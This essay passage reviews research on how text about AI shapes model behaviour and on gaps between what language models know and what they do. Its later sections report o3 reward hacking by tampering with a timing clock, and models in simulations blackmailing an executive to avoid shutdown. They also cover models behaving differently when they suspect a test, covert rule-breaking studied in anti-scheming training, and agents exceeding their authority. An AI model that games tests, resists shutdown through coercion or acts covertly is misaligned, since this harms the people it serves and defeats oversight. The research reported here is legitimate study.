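Recent experiments suggest that the corpus affects a model's behavioral tendencies as well as its knowledge, and that text about AI matters in particular. This qualifies the argument so far, which treated the corpus as a source of knowledge and post-training as the source of motives.

The corpus contains many descriptions of AIs that lie, scheme and kill their makers, in novels, films and warnings by researchers. A model that people address as an AI might act as these texts describe, since they are most of what it has read about how an AI acts. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. Adding artificial documents about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against what people intend, made the models noticeably more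 misaligned. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned behaviour from 45 to 9 per cent. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

The researchers' summary, also titled *Alignment Pretraining*, reports that removing most of the text about AI from the corpus also made models less misaligned, so ordinary writing about AI seems to have been doing some harm. When the researchers gave the finished models further, harmless training, the models drifted back towards their behaviour before post-training. Models pretrained with mostly bad examples therefore got worse, while those pretrained with only good examples got better.

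These results count against the idea that wide reading leads to good conduct. The models had the same opportunity to learn about human morality, but their rate of misbehaviour varied fivefold depending on what they read about AI. The results are also encouraging, because they show that reading can affect something like motive as well as knowledge, and developers choose what a model reads. However, Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as these models, and a larger model may be better at distinguishing fiction about AI from a description of itself.

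*Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* lists a 2025 experiment, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, that gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training in a way the designers did not intend, such as altering the tests that check a program. The researchers trained a model on documents that discussed this behaviour without demonstrating it, and the model then did more of it. But the model saw these documents in a separate round of training after pretraining, which made them far more prominent than the same text would be if scattered through trillions of tokens. Most ordinary kinds of post-training then sharply reduced the behaviour.

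One participant in the discussion of *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* wanted to see whether the effect would persist if researchers scattered pessimistic text through the pretraining corpus. Tice and colleagues have since shown that text about AI can matter during pretraining too, at least when they deliberately increase its share. A few alarming novels among millions of books make up a much smaller share. It would be premature to stop writing about dangerous AI on this evidence, especially since developers who worry about such text can filter it out.

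## Experiments on models that know better than they act

An agent may foresee a harm, and be trained to give that harm some weight in its choices, but still do the harmful thing. Researchers use the term "knowing-doing gap" for the difference between what a model can state or represent correctly and what it then does. The term covers three failures. A model may write out a correct plan and not follow it. Its internal calculations may contain the right answer in a form that researchers can read, while its output is wrong. Or it may call an act wrong and then do it. Fixing one of these failures may not fix the others.

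### A plan the model doesn't follow

The clearest measurement comes from a simple game in which a player gets fifty presses on a row of coloured buttons. Each press gives a random reward, and each button has its own fixed average, which the player doesn't know. The player has to divide the presses between the button that has given the best rewards so far and buttons that might turn out to be better. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after the levers on slot machines.

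A standard solution is the upper-confidence-bound rule, which gives every button a score and presses the one with the highest:

score = average payment so far + α × √(ln t ÷ n)

Here t is the total number of presses, n is the number of presses of this button, and α sets how much the rule favours exploring. Suppose α is 1 and the player has made twenty presses, so ln t is about 3. A button that averaged 0.6 over twelve presses scores 0.6 + √(3 ÷ 12), or 1.1. One that averaged 0.3 over three presses scores 0.3 + √(3 ÷ 3), or 1.3. The player presses the second button, because three presses are poor evidence. For a button nobody has pressed, n is zero and the score is infinite, so the player tries every button once before pressing any button again.

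In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma 2 27B play 64 of these games. Before each press, the model had to write out the rule, compute the scores and then act on them. The researchers counted its reasoning as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button, even when the arithmetic was slightly off.

The model's reasoning was correct about nine times in ten. (The main text gives 87 per cent, an appendix gives 89, and the figures in a chart in the published version, *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2026), add up to 90.) In that chart, when the reasoning was correct, the model pressed the highest-scoring button only about 24 per cent of the time. About 64 per cent of the time it made what the researchers call a greedy choice, pressing the highest-scoring of the buttons it had already tried.

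By these definitions, a choice counts as greedy only if the rule called for a button that the model had never pressed. Most of the gap therefore comes from a single failure, not trying new buttons. The same omission is also counted many times, because if a model ignores two buttons early on and never goes back to them, every later press counts as another error.

An example game that the researchers wrote as training material shows why it matters to try every button. On their first presses, green scored 1.41, red 0.45, and blue -1.91. A greedy player would have pressed green again, but the rule selected yellow, which was untried. After ten presses, green's average had fallen to 0.54 and red's had risen to 1.13.

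Schmied and colleagues then trained two smaller versions of Gemma by reinforcement learning, using the payments in the game as the reward. Before training, the version with 2 billion parameters tried about 40 per cent of the buttons in games with ten, and training raised this by 12 percentage points. It also tended to repeat whichever button appeared most often in its record of the game, even if that button paid badly. Training cut the share of such choices from 70 to 35 per cent when the record contained up to ten repetitions. The same method worked for noughts and crosses, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. The model's average result against an opponent that moved at random rose from 0.15 to 0.75, and against a very strong program it went from losing nearly every game to drawing.

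The trained models still explored less well than the rule. The researchers compared reasoning with choices in the 27-billion-parameter model, which they did not train in this way, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from following correct plans more often. Gemma 2 also dates from 2024, and the researchers left the largest models to later work.

### A hazard the answers miss

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, looked inside a model for knowledge that was missing from its answers. They gave 400 short patient cases to Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. Doctors had judged that 144 of the cases described a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction or an obstetric emergency. The model flagged 65 of the 144, or 45.1 per cent, and raised a false alarm in about 16 per cent of the harmless cases.

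The researchers then trained a probe, a small statistical model for predicting some fact from the numbers inside a network while the network processes a text. The probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 98.2 per cent. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen hazardous case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would get 50 per cent.

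Basu and colleagues subtract 45 from 98 and report a gap of 53 points, but the two figures measure different things. A set of yes-or-no answers has an AUROC too, which is the average of the share of hazards it catches and the share of harmless cases it clears:

(45.1 + 84.4) ÷ 2 = about 65 per cent

On a common measure, then, the gap is still large, at about 33 points, but some of it may come from how the researchers assembled the cases. A doctor invented half of them, and the other half were real messages. The invented half contains 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 harmless cases, so a probe that could only tell the doctor's writing from the real messages would score about 83 per cent. The actual probe already scored 95.4 per cent at an early stage of the network's calculation, which suggests that it could rely heavily on wording.

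The scoring of the model's answers was also flawed. A program searched them for words that indicate urgency, so it could have counted sound advice in unexpected words as a miss. The model probably contains more information about hazards than its answers show, but 98.2 per cent is too high an estimate of how much it contains.

### A tool left unused

An agent should use a calculator for calculations it can't do reliably. Which calculations those are depends on the model, since a large model may manage a multiplication that a small one gets wrong. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) therefore asked each of four models every question ten times without any tool. If a model got any of the ten wrong, they counted the tool as necessary for that model and question. They then offered a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems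 and a search tool for 817 factual questions, and recorded whether each model used the tool.

Models' tool use didn't match their need for a tool in 26.5 to 54.0 per cent of the arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8 per cent of the factual questions. These figures include cases where a model used a tool it didn't need, which wastes time but does little harm. Cases where a model didn't use a tool it needed are more worrying, and their frequency can be calculated from the researchers' counts.

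| Model | Needed the calculator, didn't use it | Needed a search, didn't make one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24% | 68% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 57% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75% | 74% |

The standard for "needed" is strict, because a model that is right nine times out of ten still counts as needing help. Even so, when these models were unsure of the answer to a factual question, they usually answered without looking anything up. An agent like this could have access to all the literature on cane toads and never consult it.

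Cheng and colleagues also trained probes to find out where the failure occurs. One probe used the model's internal numbers to predict whether it needed the tool, and another used them to predict whether it would call the tool. In most of the models, the first probe could detect the need fairly easily for arithmetic. Factual questions were harder, probably because a long sum looks more difficult than a question about an obscure fact. When the researchers followed individual questions through two of the models, they found that most of the errors arose after the signal had formed. The probe correctly detected whether the tool was needed, but the model did the opposite. This happened even when the signal was very strong, so uncertainty about the need doesn't explain it.

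### A maze with a locked door

In October 2026 Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate three reasons for a bad move. An agent may be wrong about where it is, it may prefer the wrong result, or it may have both right and still choose badly. They put gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a small maze drawn in text characters, where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Probes estimated what the model represented about its position. From its moves, the researchers inferred which positions it acted as if it preferred. They then computed

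belief–action gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move it made

using the model's own estimated beliefs and preferences for both terms. The gap is zero if the model does the best it can by its own lights, even if its beliefs are false.

Over 3,194 moves, the gap averaged 0.467 when the researchers made the model move at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. But the probe correctly identified the model's square 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and only 13.1 per cent after, so the improvement in its moves doesn't seem to come from a sharper picture of the maze.

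The size of the improvement is uncertain, because some of the drop in the gap may come from a better estimate of the model's preferences. The researchers inferred one set of preferences from moves made without reasoning and another from moves made with it. The first set correctly predicted only 29.2 per cent of new moves, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four directions, and the second predicted 45.2 per cent.

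Other results don't depend on those estimates. In three cases the model correctly reported, in answer to a separate question, that a wall blocked a direction, and then moved in that direction. The researchers also tracked which move the model favoured as its reasoning went on, and found that it changed 682 times. Only 14 of those changes coincided with any of the model's reported facts about the maze changing from right to wrong or from wrong to right. This model therefore rarely switched moves because it had corrected a mistake about its surroundings.

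### Why a readable signal may not be usable knowledge

A probe's success shows that the information is present in the model and that the right probe can extract it, but it doesn't show that the model can use it. The probe's training also contributes to its success. Cheng and colleagues trained their probe on the results of ten test runs per question, so it had learned from a record of the model's failures that the model never saw.

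If a signal controls what a model does, changing the signal should change the model's behaviour. Basu and colleagues tried this in several ways, but Qwen's answers mostly stayed the same. They also tested Steerling-8B, a model whose computation passes through thousands of labelled medical concepts that a user can strengthen or weaken.

| What the researchers changed | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
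|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts in Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| 20 internal features linked to hazards in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen's internal state, moved moderately towards that of successful cases | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| The same, ten times as strongly | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Turning down random concepts worked about as well as turning down the ones linked to hazards. Only the strongest push on Qwen clearly did more good than harm, and it left three quarters of the misses uncorrected. Even that result may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers derived the direction of the push from the same cases they tested it on.

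Okcu and colleagues got a similar result in the maze. When they pushed the model's internal state towards a particular move, the model made that move 3.6 per cent of the time, exactly as often as it did after a random push of the same size. They add that this doesn't prove the model ignores the information, since they may have pushed in the wrong place.

Cheng and colleagues offer a partial explanation. At the point where the model produces its next token, the direction inside the network that distinguishes "tool needed" from "not needed" is nearly at right angles to the direction that distinguishes using a tool from not using it. A change along one direction therefore causes little change along the other.

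Finding a concept inside a well-read AI is therefore weak evidence that the AI will act sensibly. A probe might detect "this animal is poisonous to predators" in an agent that is about to order the animal.

### Acting against a stated value

People often fail to live by values they sincerely profess, and researchers have looked for the same thing in models. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked models how far they agreed with each of 56 values, such as loyalty or wealth, across twelve countries and eleven topics. They then asked the models to choose between an action that fit the value and one that went against it. The choices often didn't match the stated values, and how often varied by model and situation. But the models were still answering a question when they chose between two written descriptions, so the study compares two kinds of statement more than it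 compares statements with behavior.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of research tasks. For example, when told to make a program faster, the model tampered with the clock that timed it. METR asked o3 ten times whether such a solution followed the user's intentions, and o3 said no every time. The model could clearly recognise a cheat when asked about it, but it is less certain whether it did so while working.

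In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* simulations, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at an invented company. In the best-known scenario, the agent learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that afternoon. When the researchers also gave the agent a goal that the shutdown would block, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Many of the models wrote down the ethical objection themselves before going ahead. Grok, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that blackmail was risky and unethical, but that it might be the most effective way to avoid being wiped. Explicit instructions not to do such things lowered the rates, but not to zero.

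Here the action followed from the reasoning, which included the ethical objection but put the goal above it. In the button game, by contrast, Gemma pressed a different button from the one its reasoning supported.

The setting was highly artificial. The researchers wrote the emails so that the threat and the means of blackmail appeared close together, and they left the agent few other ways to reach its goal. The rates therefore don't measure how often an office assistant would blackmail its employer. Claude Opus 4 may also have detected this artificiality. When the researchers asked it to consider first whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that the situation was a test.

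According to Anthropic, no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has resorted to blackmail in this evaluation. This is real progress, but the scenario has been well known since 2025, and a model that recognises it may behave well for that reason alone. In 2026 developers also disclosed that agents had exceeded their authority on real computer networks, though such incidents do not by themselves show that the agents recognised the limits they crossed.

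### What researchers mean by wisdom

People who say that an AI "would know better" usually mean something like wisdom. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and Building Wise Machines*, define wisdom as the ability to deal with problems that calculation can't settle because the goals are unclear, the situation is new or nobody can put probabilities on the outcomes. People handle such problems partly through rules of thumb, and they use metacognition, or thinking about their own thinking, to decide which rule to trust. Metacognition includes recognising the limits of one's knowledge, considering other people's perspectives and fitting one's response to the circumstances. Johnson and colleagues argue that present AI systems are particularly weak at metacognition.

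"Try everything once" is an excellent rule in the button game, where a bad button uses up only one of fifty presses. It is a terrible rule for releasing predators, because nobody can take them back. Gemma's preference for the familiar is a fault in the game, but it would be safer for that decision. The training corpus contains plenty of advice in favour of both experimenting and caution, and an agent has to work out which applies in each case.

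Looking at a plan from another standpoint can also reveal facts. If anyone in 1935 had considered the cane toad scheme from the standpoint of a native animal that eats frogs, they might have asked what would happen when it ate a toad.

The experiments on tools complicate the view that models lack metacognition. In arithmetic, something in the network tracked the limits of the model's ability, but the model was poor at turning this into a call for help. A model could therefore describe its own limits well and still not act on them. The studies in which people rated models' moral advice would miss this failure because they measured only words. A test of wisdom would have to measure what an agent does when a task is beyond its ability.

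Johnson and colleagues expect better metacognition to make AI more reliable in new situations and safer. The gain in reliability seems likely, but safety depends on what the system is trying to do, since the same abilities would help a con man deceive people.

### What narrows the gap

Longer reasoning helps most when a model's difficulty is carrying out a plan. Schmied and colleagues usually let their models write up to 256 tokens before each press. When they doubled this limit during reinforcement learning, the 2-billion-parameter model played as well as a trained model more than four times its size. When they allowed no written reasoning, training barely brought the smaller model up to the level it had reached with reasoning before training.

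But longer reasoning isn't always more deliberation. In the maze, the model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning, often some 500 tokens before the text stated a decision. Okcu and colleagues could also change the model's choice by adding one sentence to its reasoning, which claimed that its second choice was correct. The model always switched if it had given its first choice a probability below 0.7, and it switched 62.5 per cent of the time even when that probability was 0.95 or more. In the blackmail scenario, models used their reasoning to justify acting despite the objection, so letting them reason for longer wouldn't obviously solve the problem.

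Reinforcement learning improves whatever the reward measures. Schmied and colleagues increased exploration by adding a one-point bonus for each untried button, which raised the share of buttons tried from 50 to 70 per cent. Optimizing a reward can also lead to reward hacking of the kind METR saw in o3. Imitation avoids this problem. After training on 32,000 games played by the upper-confidence-bound rule, the small model did about as well as the rule. But imitation needs an expert that already has the right answer, and there is none for a new predator in an unfamiliar valley.

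Developers can also take a decision away from the model. When Schmied and colleagues made Gemma 2 27B try every button once at the start, it performed almost as well as the rule. Cheng and colleagues let their probe decide whether the model used a tool, by forcing or blocking the call. On arithmetic problems that the probe had not seen before, wrong decisions fell from 42 to 9 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 38 to 15 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. On factual questions, where the signal was weaker, they fell from 30 to 20 and from 29 to 16 per cent. An ordinary rule, such as requiring a person's signature before the agent orders a live animal, works in the same way without a probe, but someone has to foresee which decisions need one.

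The best evidence on models that act against their stated values comes from training on written principles. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to recall a short set of rules against deception and reason about them before acting. They tested the models for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information, in many situations unlike those in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

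Such a large drop suggests that training can make a model act on principles it can already state. But the trained models also remarked more often that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, so it accounts for part of the drop. Some serious failures also remained. At a rate of 0.4 per cent, an agent would still act covertly in about four of every thousand such situations.
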